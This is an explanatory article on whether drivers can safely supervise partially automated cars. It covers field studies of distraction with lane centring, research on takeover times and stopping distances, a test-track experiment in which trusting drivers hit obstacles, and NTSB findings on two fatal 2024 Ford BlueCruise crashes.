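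| Group and weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Secondary tasks, manual | Secondary tasks, Pilot Assist | Hands off, manual | Hands off, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
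| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Groups A and B both did fewer secondary tasks with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, and more in the last two. But the earlier result came from group A, so only group B is a fresh test of whether distraction grows in this way.

Group B's drivers did become more distracted, but in a different way. Group A's drivers took their hands off the wheel and handled their phones. Group B's drivers kept hold of the wheel almost constantly and used electronics less than before, but in the last two weeks they spent nearly a quarter of their time with Pilot Assist on things like eating and grooming. The odds of those activities were about 24 times as high as in the first two weeks. However, the group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so the result is based on less than nine minutes of these activities,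 and a few drivers eating breakfast on the way to work could account for it.

In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS told the public that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, which was true in the last two weeks of the month. Over the whole month, however, the published hours and percentages imply that groups A and B each spent about 11% of their time with Pilot Assist on secondary tasks, slightly less than when driving manually (14% for A and 12% for B).

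Drivers in Group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start and did not become more distracted, so they did not repeat the pattern of gradual change. They supplied about 26 of the study's 31.5 hours of Pilot Assist driving. In the last two weeks, however, the estimated odds ratio for secondary tasks was 1.34, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.59, so the difference from manual driving was no longer statistically reliable, although the increase in hands-off driving still was. The odds ratio accounts for repeated observations of the same person and is lower than the raw percentages suggest, which may mean that a few heavy users produced much of the gap.

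Nobody can say why group C was different, because the researchers changed more than one thing. For group C, they recruited people who drove at least 100 miles a week on motorways, where lane centring works best. The training also differed. Groups A and B heard mainly where the systems work and what their limits are, while group C heard about the benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate them. If the training made the difference, that would fit the earlier evidence that names and advertisements shape what drivers expect. The difference could also be chance. Group C's drivers held a phone for 9% of all their driving, compared with less than 2% in the other groups, and one or two people with that habit could shift the average for a group of nine.

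The more urgent warnings did not stop drivers in group C from doing secondary tasks, but Volvo designed the warnings to respond when drivers take their hands off the wheel, and a driver can eat with one hand still on it. Tesla drivers in another IIHS trial learned to respond to similar reminders by quickly nudging the wheel.

The trials are therefore only weak evidence that distraction grows steadily over a month, but somewhat better evidence that drivers who are used to lane centring do more secondary tasks with it than without it.

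### Larger studies

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, commissioned a larger field study, the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*. Researchers lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, roughly 25 times the distance in the analysis of the three Volvo groups. Automated steering and speed control were both on for about a third of those miles.

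Virginia Tech researchers compared two sets of field data for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), a US research charity. In one set, using ACC and lane keeping together raised the odds of any secondary task by 50%, and of tasks that occupied the eyes or hands by 80%. The other set showed no such increase. The researchers link the increase to experience, since drivers who had used such systems before were almost twice as likely to be distracted with them on. This fits groups A and B in the Volvo study, who were careful at first, but it doesn't explain group C, most of whom had never driven a car with ACC.

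Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, used four sets of field data, including drivers with and without experience of Level 2. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the system was active than when it was available but switched off. Those without experience spent longer on tasks that used the centre screen or instrument panel. Being unfamiliar with a car may therefore add some distraction, whether or not the car is steering itself.

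IIHS still holds that drivers are more likely to be distracted when using adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Its head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, repeated this in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* in 2026.

### MIT's favourable finding about Autopilot

In 2019, MIT researchers led by Lex Fridman published *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, which Tesla's Elon Musk quoted as evidence for Autopilot's safety. They examined 18,928 occasions when control passed from Autopilot back to the driver and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. According to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei, a reader of the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before the difficulty developed in 90.6% of these situations and reacted promptly in 4.5%, with the remaining 4.9% classed as "other". Drivers never reacted slowly or missed a situation. They used Autopilot often,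 for 34.8% of about 323,000 miles.

The researchers concluded that drivers had not come to trust Autopilot so much that they lost "functional vigilance", the ability to detect critical signals and to judge when to supervise the car and when to drive it. This finding and the Volvo researchers' finding can both be true. A driver who eats a sandwich on an empty motorway and takes over before a difficult junction is vigilant in this sense, but the Volvo researchers would have counted the sandwich as a distraction.

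However, the MIT researchers chose situations in a way that made a good result likely. They looked only at moments when the driver had control again. If a driver overlooked a hazard and the car dealt with it, Autopilot stayed on and the moment was left out of the sample. The data also contained no crashes. This method would therefore have found close to zero missed hazards even if the drivers had been fairly inattentive.

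The journalist Edward Niedermeyer raised other objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. MIT had recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where many users are fans of the company and some own its shares. Fans and shareholders might drive more carefully than usual for a study that could vindicate the car. The paper had also not been peer reviewed. Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, and that this and other signs of a pro-Tesla bias had affected his own view of the work.

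He also credited the MIT researchers with stating several limits of their study. They accepted that vigilance might fall over a longer period. They also thought that drivers might have stayed alert because they had learned where Autopilot failed. If so, drivers would become less vigilant as the system improved, much as people in the 1993 laboratory experiments monitored consistently reliable automation less well.

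MIT's later studies are less reassuring. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, coded where 16 Tesla owners looked and how they held the wheel. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, the owners looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Fatigue from long supervision can't explain such an immediate change. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, based on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations, reports that glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on and that fewer of them were related to driving.

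### A study with control conditions

Better contrary evidence comes from the University of Utah. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues filmed people for six to eight weeks and included control conditions to compare assisted and manual driving under similar circumstances. In a fuller report on the project, *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior under partial vehicle automation*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) found that automation had no effect on fatigue and that drivers used it less when driving was demanding.

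Drivers multitasked more as the weeks passed, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the report, suggests that they may simply have become comfortable in the research car, with or without automation. The Volvo data partly support this explanation. In manual driving, the share of time group A spent on secondary tasks rose from 12.1% to 16.8%, and group C's share also rose, although group B's fell. A researcher who looked only at assisted driving would have attributed all of the growth to the automation.

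The Utah team also tested workload on separate drives at the beginning and end of the project. Participants responded to a simple signal while driving, and a slow response suggests that the driver has little attention to spare. The results suggested that workload was higher with Level 2 automation, which is consistent with the laboratory finding that watching is demanding. But participants were asked to pay attention on these test drives, and they may put in less effort in everyday driving.

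### What else could explain the differences?

Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they tend to do so on easy roads. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, which covers 47 vehicles, reports that most use was on motorways. On trips that included some Level 2 driving, the system was active for an average of 7.2 of 22.8 minutes. Road conditions also affect attention directly. In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, Morando found that where drivers look depends closely on lighting and whether they are following another car, as well as on the automation.

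As an invented example, suppose drivers spend half their time in heavy traffic and half in light traffic. They do secondary tasks 10% of the time in heavy traffic and 20% of the time in light traffic, whether or not the system is on. They have the system on for 20% of their time in heavy traffic and 80% of their time in light traffic.

- With the system on, secondary tasks take up 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18% of the time.
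- With the system off, they take up 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

The odds ratio is 1.6, although the system has no effect on anyone's behaviour. In the Volvo study, Reagan and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing only motorway driving above 25 mph, but they did not adjust for traffic. Differences in traffic could plausibly explain a modest gap between assisted and manual driving. They are a less convincing explanation for an odds ratio of 8 or more for hands-off driving, because even in light traffic, few people let go of the wheel unless the car is steering.

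Volunteers also know that a camera is recording them. Most probably behave better because of it, so these studies may underestimate how often drivers behave badly. This affects the comparison between assisted and manual driving less, since the camera records both. But people may forget about the camera after a week or two, and researchers could mistake the resulting change in behavior for growing complacency about the automation.

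Small samples are harder to fix, because someone has to code the video. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, but its video shows only the road ahead, so it can't show whether the driver was looking. The Volvo study filmed the drivers, but there were few of them, nearly all well educated and all from around Boston. Its cars also date from 2017 and detected inattention only through the steering wheel. Drivers may behave differently in a new car with a camera pointed at their eyes.

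Even if careful measurements show that drivers do more secondary tasks while automation is on, they may not show why. Automation may lead people to text, or people who want to text may switch it on first. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and Virginia Tech to examine this. The researchers plan to use recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, to compare periods when a Level 2 system was active with periods when it was available but off. They will look for secondary tasks and drowsiness, and assess how each contributed to crashes and near crashes. They also want to know whether drivers switch the system on because they are about to do something distracting or are getting sleepy. The foundation has published the plan without results.

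The existing findings are more worrying if automation leads drivers to read messages when they would otherwise have watched the road. If they would have read the messages anyway, they may be safer doing so in a car that keeps itself in its lane.

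## Can a supervising driver take back control in time?

A driver who has been reading a message can still avoid a crash by taking over soon enough. In a takeover, the driver resumes control, either because the car requests it or because the driver sees the need. In experiments, people usually do this within two or three seconds. But a car at motorway speed travels a long way in that time, and some drivers take far longer or never respond.

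### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is travelling at 33 m/s (119 km/h, or 74 mph) with ACC and lane centring on. The driver is looking at a phone, and a van has stopped in the lane ahead.

| Step | What the driver has to do | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Register an alert, or sense that something is wrong | The car gives no alert, or only a silent message on the display |
| Look up | Move the eyes from the phone to the road | Drowsiness, or a message that is hard to leave |
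| Understand the scene | See that the van is stationary and find out what is in the next lane | Darkness or heavy traffic |
| Choose | Decide whether to step in, and whether to brake or steer | Expecting the car to brake by itself |
| Act | Move the hands to the wheel or a foot to the brake | A phone in the hand |
| Stabilise the car | Return to a steady speed and course | An abrupt first movement, or manual skill that has faded, as it can in pilots |

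Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, studied how drivers took back control of real cars on a test track and on public roads. After a takeover request, drivers looked at the instrument panel, put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals, but the order and timing varied from person to person. A driver may also brake before understanding why it is necessary.

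Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request or the critical event until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It doesn't include the time needed to stabilise the car or show whether the driver understood the scene. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving* (2025), drivers had eight seconds to respond to a request and could do so by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A driver could press it promptly without knowing the reason for the request.

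### Why understanding takes longer than moving

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance, divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, understanding and prediction. In the example, the driver first sees the van, then realises it is standing still, then predicts that a car in the left-hand mirror will block a lane change.

A driver can take hold of the wheel quickly because it is always in the same place. Finding out what is happening on the road takes longer, because the driver has to check the windscreen and mirrors one at a time. A single glance in the mirror shows where a car is, but the driver has to watch it for a moment, or look twice, to tell whether it is catching up. A driver who has been watching all along already has most of this information, but one who has just looked up may not know about a motorcycle that moved into the blind spot ten seconds ago.

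Evidence from real driving fits this account. Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving. In that time, the car in the example would travel almost 500 m. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Pipkorn and others in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. After a request, the share of gaze on the instruments rose to 40%, then fell below 30% once the driver was back in control. The request may have drawn their eyes there if it appeared on the display.

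Drivers may look away from the road for long periods even when they have no other task. Cai and colleagues gave their 34 participants nothing else to do, but in the simulator's automated mode they still looked at the car's display for long periods.

Gaze is only an indirect measure of situation awareness, and drivers don't always need to know everything that is happening around them. A driver who looks up and sees an obvious hazard straight ahead may be able to brake for it without knowing anything else about the traffic, but steering round it safely also requires knowing what is in the next lane.

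### How long do takeovers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or test condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Because the standard deviation measures variation among averages rather than individual drivers, a designer can't use it to estimate how many drivers would be slow.

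The researchers also compared conditions within the same study, which better indicates what causes a difference. The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Average difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | 1.33 s slower |
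| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic, compared with none | 0.49 s slower |
| A visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| An audible request, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 s faster |

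Holding something seems to delay a takeover more than looking at something does. In an earlier experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert. Drivers may still regain situation awareness slowly, because they can recognise an alert without knowing anything about the traffic.

Drivers take longer to take over when the situation is less urgent, which shows that takeover time partly reflects choice. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, which mostly meant that a collision was no more than eight seconds away. They averaged 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 at low urgency. People with more time may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. The longest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.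 Fast takeovers aren't always safe, since drivers under pressure sometimes brake or steer dangerously hard.

The overall mean therefore overstates how long people need in an emergency. Simulators may inflate it further, because nearly all the studies used them and people may feel less danger in a simulator and respond more slowly than on a road. But the mean is too optimistic in another way, because most studies tested the same people repeatedly, and they were about a second faster the second time. An owner may face a first emergency after months of uneventful driving.

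*Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 people in a driving simulator while they did no other task, a memory task or a phone conversation. Takeover times differed between the tasks, whereas the earlier meta-analysis had found no clear difference for mentally demanding tasks. The new study was a small pilot, and participants always met the unexpected pedestrian before the crash scene, so practice could have affected how they handled the second event. The researchers also collected a week of sleep and stress data from most participants, to eventually learn when a particular driver is likely to be slow.

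### Slow drivers and the distance they need

If the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, the distance it needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 33 m/s, a driver who needs 3 seconds to respond travels 99 m before braking. Firm braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 33² / 14 = 78 m, so the car stops after about 177 m. Each extra second of response time adds 33 m.

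| Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 66 m | 78 m | 144 m |
| 3 s | 99 m | 78 m | 177 m |
| 5 s | 165 m | 78 m | 243 m |
| 8 s | 264 m | 78 m | 342 m |

If the van is 177 m away when timing starts, a driver who responds in 3 seconds barely stops in time. A driver who needs 4 seconds has 45 m left for braking and hits the van at about 21 m/s (77 km/h). One who needs 5 seconds has only 12 m left and hits it at about 30 m/s (109 km/h). Anyone who takes longer than about 5.4 seconds hits the van at full speed.

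Because of this, two groups with the same mean can have very different results. For example, one group might have 100 drivers who all respond in 3 seconds, and another might have 95 who respond in 2.5 seconds and five who take 12 seconds. The second group's mean is slightly lower, at 2.98 seconds, but five of its drivers hit the van without braking.

Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time usually had a wider spread too, so the mean gives some information about slow drivers. But they warn that a crash may involve a very rare response, such as a sleeping driver's, and that their results can't establish how much time is safe. The means also exclude people who never responded, because they had no takeover time.

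According to one earlier review, less than seven seconds is too little time for a fully distracted driver to take back control, while ten seconds seemed adequate according to another. At 33 m/s, a car covers 231 m in seven seconds and 330 m in ten. A conditionally automated car, which lets the driver look away, has to detect situations it cannot handle that far ahead or be able to slow down by itself. In a partially automated car, the driver may get no warning.

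### When the car gives no warning

A takeover request alerts the driver and makes clear that they have to act. A Level 2 car can sometimes issue one, for example when its camera loses the lane lines and lane centring is about to switch off. But it can't warn the driver about a van that it hasn't detected or has classified as a false alarm. The driver then has to both notice the van and realise that the car won't respond to it.

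*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes a crash on a Chinese urban expressway in December 2022. A car with Level 2 assistance switched on was approaching roadworks at night. It gave no warning or takeover prompt, braked and steered only when it was close to the site, and hit an engineering vehicle.

Most research on takeover times is about cars that warn the driver with a takeover request. Of the 520 average times that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 34 came from conditions without a request. Those times were measured from the critical event, and their mean was 2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75 seconds with a request. The two sets of conditions differed in other ways, so this difference doesn't show that requests slow drivers down. In studies that compared the two directly, people were faster with a request.

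Comparisons with manual driving are less encouraging. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers in a simulator faced three hazards that developed into real conflicts. They made their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off Level 2 than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most of them acted proactively when driving manually.

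### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Drivers may also fail to take over after they have looked up and seen the hazard. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had Volvo employees supervise a highly reliable assisted car on a Swedish test track. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. Then the lead vehicle swerved, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also see the object briefly several seconds earlier. In the two experiments that tested whether drivers would avoid the object themselves, the assisted car did not brake or warn them.

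Of the 76 drivers in those experiments, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. All 76 had been told what their job was, 16 through written instructions to supervise continuously and 60 in a half-hour course that included an example of the car failing to detect an obstacle. They also received reminders if they looked away for too long.

Keeping their hands on the wheel didn't help drivers either. Of the 60 drivers who took the course, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't. These groups are too small to rule out a modest effect. But Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed video of the same drivers and found that those with their hands on the wheel didn't start steering any earlier.

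The drivers' expectations explain the crashes better. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. One driver had been about to steer round the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Pipkorn and colleagues compared drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the event with those who reported low trust. The times in the table are medians, in seconds before the car reached the object.

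| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers started to steer 0.8 seconds later. A car at 70 km/h travels about 16 m in that time. In terms of the six steps, trust seems to have delayed the decision to step in more than it delayed noticing. Noticing may still have mattered within the high-trust group, because drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who avoided the object, though this difference wasn't statistically reliable.

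About half of the 21 drivers who crashed neither steered nor braked. They had no takeover time, so a mean takeover time excludes them, although they are the drivers a safety engineer most needs to know about.

The 28% figure isn't an estimate of what would happen on public roads. Participants knew they were in an experiment, with staff in the back seat, and some said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. No comparison group drove manually through the same event. Drivers also rated their trust afterwards, when those who had just failed to act might offer trust as the reason. The experiment does show that instructions, a clear view of the obstacle and hands on the wheel are not enough to make every driver intervene.

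Later tests of the same event support the explanation that the drivers were unsure who had to act. Pipkorn reports that nobody crashed when an automated driving system issued a takeover request before the object appeared. By the time it appeared, the drivers were back in control and knew that avoiding it was up to them. But they had also had time to prepare, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from knowing they were responsible.

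Simulator studies suggested that people drive worse for a while after resuming control, with slower reactions and harsher avoidance manoeuvres. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested this with 17 drivers in a roadworks zone on a test track. In a thesis that includes this experiment and later ones on public roads, Pipkorn could not confirm severe effects of this kind after automated driving. This is reassuring for drivers whose cars can request a takeover early enough, but it doesn't help a Level 2 driver whose car has failed to recognise the hazard.

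### What this means for measuring attention by gaze

All but one of the 76 drivers in the Volvo experiments kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds before they reached the object, so a camera that tracks the driver's eyes would have classed nearly all of them as attentive. Such a camera can detect when a driver is unlikely to see a hazard, for example because they are looking at a phone, but not whether a driver who sees the hazard expects the car to brake. Victor and colleagues concluded that looking at the road is necessary for avoiding a crash but not sufficient.

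Gaze over a longer period may be more informative. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a separate analysis of the half-hour before the event, in which 70% of the drivers who later crashed had given little visual attention to the road ahead. Slow responses to the attention reminders and a gaze that stayed unusually concentrated on the centre of the road were also signs of higher risk. A monitoring system that scored drivers only on looking ahead would therefore have given some of the riskiest drivers its best scores.

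The field studies of owners and volunteers have the same weakness when they measure eyes off the road. They can count the drivers who would not have seen a stopped van, but they miss drivers who would have seen it and still let the car hit it. To find those drivers, researchers have to create a situation in which the car fails to act and record whether the driver intervenes. They can do that safely only on a test track or in a simulator.

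## What have crash investigations found about failed supervision?

When a driver fails to act before a crash, investigators sometimes have a good record of the last few seconds, because newer cars may store their speed, the state of their automation and where the driver was looking. The NTSB used such records to reconstruct two fatal crashes in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car.

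| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
| The Ford's speed | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| People killed | The driver of the stopped car | The drivers of two stopped cars |
| Ford driver's alcohol level | Police saw no signs of intoxication | About 0.14–0.19 g/dL (legal standard: 0.08) |
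| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Gaze in the last 5 seconds | On the road for 1 s in total | Towards the windscreen throughout |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None by driver or car | None by driver or car |

In each case, a driver just ahead of the Ford avoided the stopped vehicle.

### San Antonio

The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was on his way to Houston and had been driving for about half an hour. He had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles, so the NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity as a factor. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The motorway was dry, straight and lit, with little traffic.

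A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. NTSB could not determine why, though the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman in a Chevrolet Cruze reached it first and changed lanes, faster than usual but without jerking the car. She then saw the crash in her mirror, and her estimates of how much later ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. NTSB concluded that the Ford had not been directly behind her, so her lane change had not suddenly revealed the Honda to the Ford's driver.

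Each of the two alerts meant the Ford's driver had looked away from the road continuously for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8. For the last 5 seconds, the car recorded his gaze five times a second. The distances in the table follow from the car's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 167 m | Central screen | 1.4 s |
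| 3.6 s | 120 m | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 s | 107 m | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 s | 53 m | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 s | 40 m | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s | 7 m | Road | 0.2 s |

Stopping from this speed with firm braking (7 m/s²) takes about 80 m. When the driver glanced up 120 m from the Honda, he had about 1.2 seconds left to start braking in time to stop. By his next glance it was too late to stop, though he might still have steered away or hit the Honda more slowly. At the second alert, 8 seconds before impact, he was about 267 m away, with more than five seconds to start braking. If he had looked up then and kept looking, he could probably have avoided the crash.

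He could learn little from his short glances at the road. On a nearly empty road at night, drivers can tell that a car ahead has stopped mainly because it looks larger as they approach. During the 0.4-second glance from 120 m, the Honda's apparent size grew by only about 12%. Drivers also don't expect to find a stopped car on an empty motorway. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watching brief clips of driving missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one.

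The NTSB calculated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. An alert comes at the end of a long glance away, so the first of these glances must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors.

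The evidence that the driver was distracted is strong, but overreliance is NTSB's inference about why he let himself be distracted. It rests on the two alerts, how briefly he glanced at the road, and signs that he understood the system's limits. Drivers of ordinary cars also look at navigation screens, and each of his last three glances at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum in NHTSA's design guidelines for such devices. The two longer glances support NTSB's view better, because few drivers would look away for five seconds at 75 mph unless they were relying on the car to steer.

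### Philadelphia

Eight days later, a 23-year-old woman was driving north on Interstate 95 in another Mach-E. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. When the Mach-E hit the Elantra, the Prius driver was standing beside the cars and the Elantra driver was getting out.

The woman had switched BlueCruise on 1 minute 43 seconds before the crash, and it had been in hands-free mode for 1 minute 26 seconds, so fatigue from a long period of supervision can't explain why she failed to respond. The San Antonio driver had switched between manual driving, ACC and BlueCruise during his half-hour trip. Neither crash fits the pattern seen in laboratory studies, in which people try to keep watch and gradually get worse at it.

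The Ford's camera recorded the woman as facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But a photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thought it was probably a phone, and found in a re-enactment that the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at a phone in that position from one looking at the road. Her phone records showed no call or text in progress. Investigators had no access to the phone, so they don't know whether she was using an app.

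This car stored more data about its own sensors than the car in San Antonio, whose BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. Its combined radar and camera system first detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 m away. The system rated its confidence in that detection 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and AEB brakes only at 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react. ACC did not slow the car either, because Ford had designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles at that speed.

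The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction. Cannabis may have worsened the effects of the alcohol, and the distraction, likely from a phone, stemmed from her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. The NTSB also found that her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed management system properly with BlueCruise. That failure let her use BlueCruise at that speed in a work zone.

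Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, according to Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford's statement is compatible with NTSB's criticism, which was of the design, including how it checked that the driver was watching. The crashes could happen without any equipment failing because the design relied largely on the driver to avoid stationary vehicles when travelling at motorway speed.

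### How far do alcohol and speed explain the Philadelphia crash?

The NTSB estimated the woman's blood alcohol level at the time of the crash by working backwards from a hospital test done about three and a half hours later. Even the low end of its range, 0.14 g/dL, is well above the legal limit. The evidence on cannabis is weaker. A laboratory found its main active ingredient in her blood, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken, and in a frequent user the drug can remain detectable long after its effects wear off.

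A drunk driver going 27 mph over the limit at three in the morning might have hit the Elantra in any car. Drunk drivers often kill people in crashes where automation plays no part. Between 2020 and 2023, about 30% to 32% of US traffic deaths occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment.

Her speed also reduced the time she had. The curve and crest of the road gave a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 m), if no other vehicle was in the way. With braking at 7 m/s², this works out as follows:

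| Speed | Time from first view to impact | Braking distance | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 7.9 s | 29 m | 6.5 s |
| 72 mph | 5.0 s | 74 m | 2.7 s |

An attentive driver going the speed limit would have had plenty of time to stop. At 72 mph, the driver had 2.7 seconds, about the average takeover time in the simulator studies, so some sober drivers would not have stopped in time either.

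A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford in the left lane may have made the Elantra even harder to see. The Genesis driver swerved round the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. If she swerved late, her car may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's driver until two or three seconds before impact. NTSB could not tell whether this happened, because the BlueCruise module had stored only two seconds of data from before the crash. The swerve was also a warning, and an attentive driver might have slowed down in response.

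NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. That is convincing for a driver at the 45 mph limit but less certain at 72 mph, particularly if the Genesis was blocking the view. NTSB also thought that at 45 mph the Ford's collision warning and AEB would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe. Driving at the limit might therefore have saved two lives, even if she was just as drunk and distracted.

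The evidence of overreliance is also weaker than in San Antonio. NTSB inferred it from the earlier alert and from how she held the phone, which avoided further alerts. But it could not interview her or establish how well she knew the system, and the car was registered to someone else with the same surname. BlueCruise may have encouraged her to pick up the phone by taking over the steering, but she might have done so anyway, as many drivers do in ordinary cars.

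The San Antonio crash is therefore the better evidence about supervision. Its driver knew the car, was only about 5 mph over the limit and showed no signs of drinking. That case has gaps too. Police judged his sobriety at the roadside because Texas does not automatically require a laboratory test after a fatal crash, and the NTSB never obtained records for the driver's second phone.

### The earlier Autopilot crashes

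The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about Tesla's Autopilot. The first fatal crash involving partial automation that it investigated was a Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands applying force to the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was on.

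In all of its earlier Level 2 investigations, the NTSB listed inattention or distraction due to overreliance among the probable causes. It also criticised carmakers for judging drivers' attention by the force on the steering wheel. A driver can watch the road with both hands in his lap, so the Williston figure of 25 seconds shows that the driver hardly steered but doesn't show how much he watched the road.

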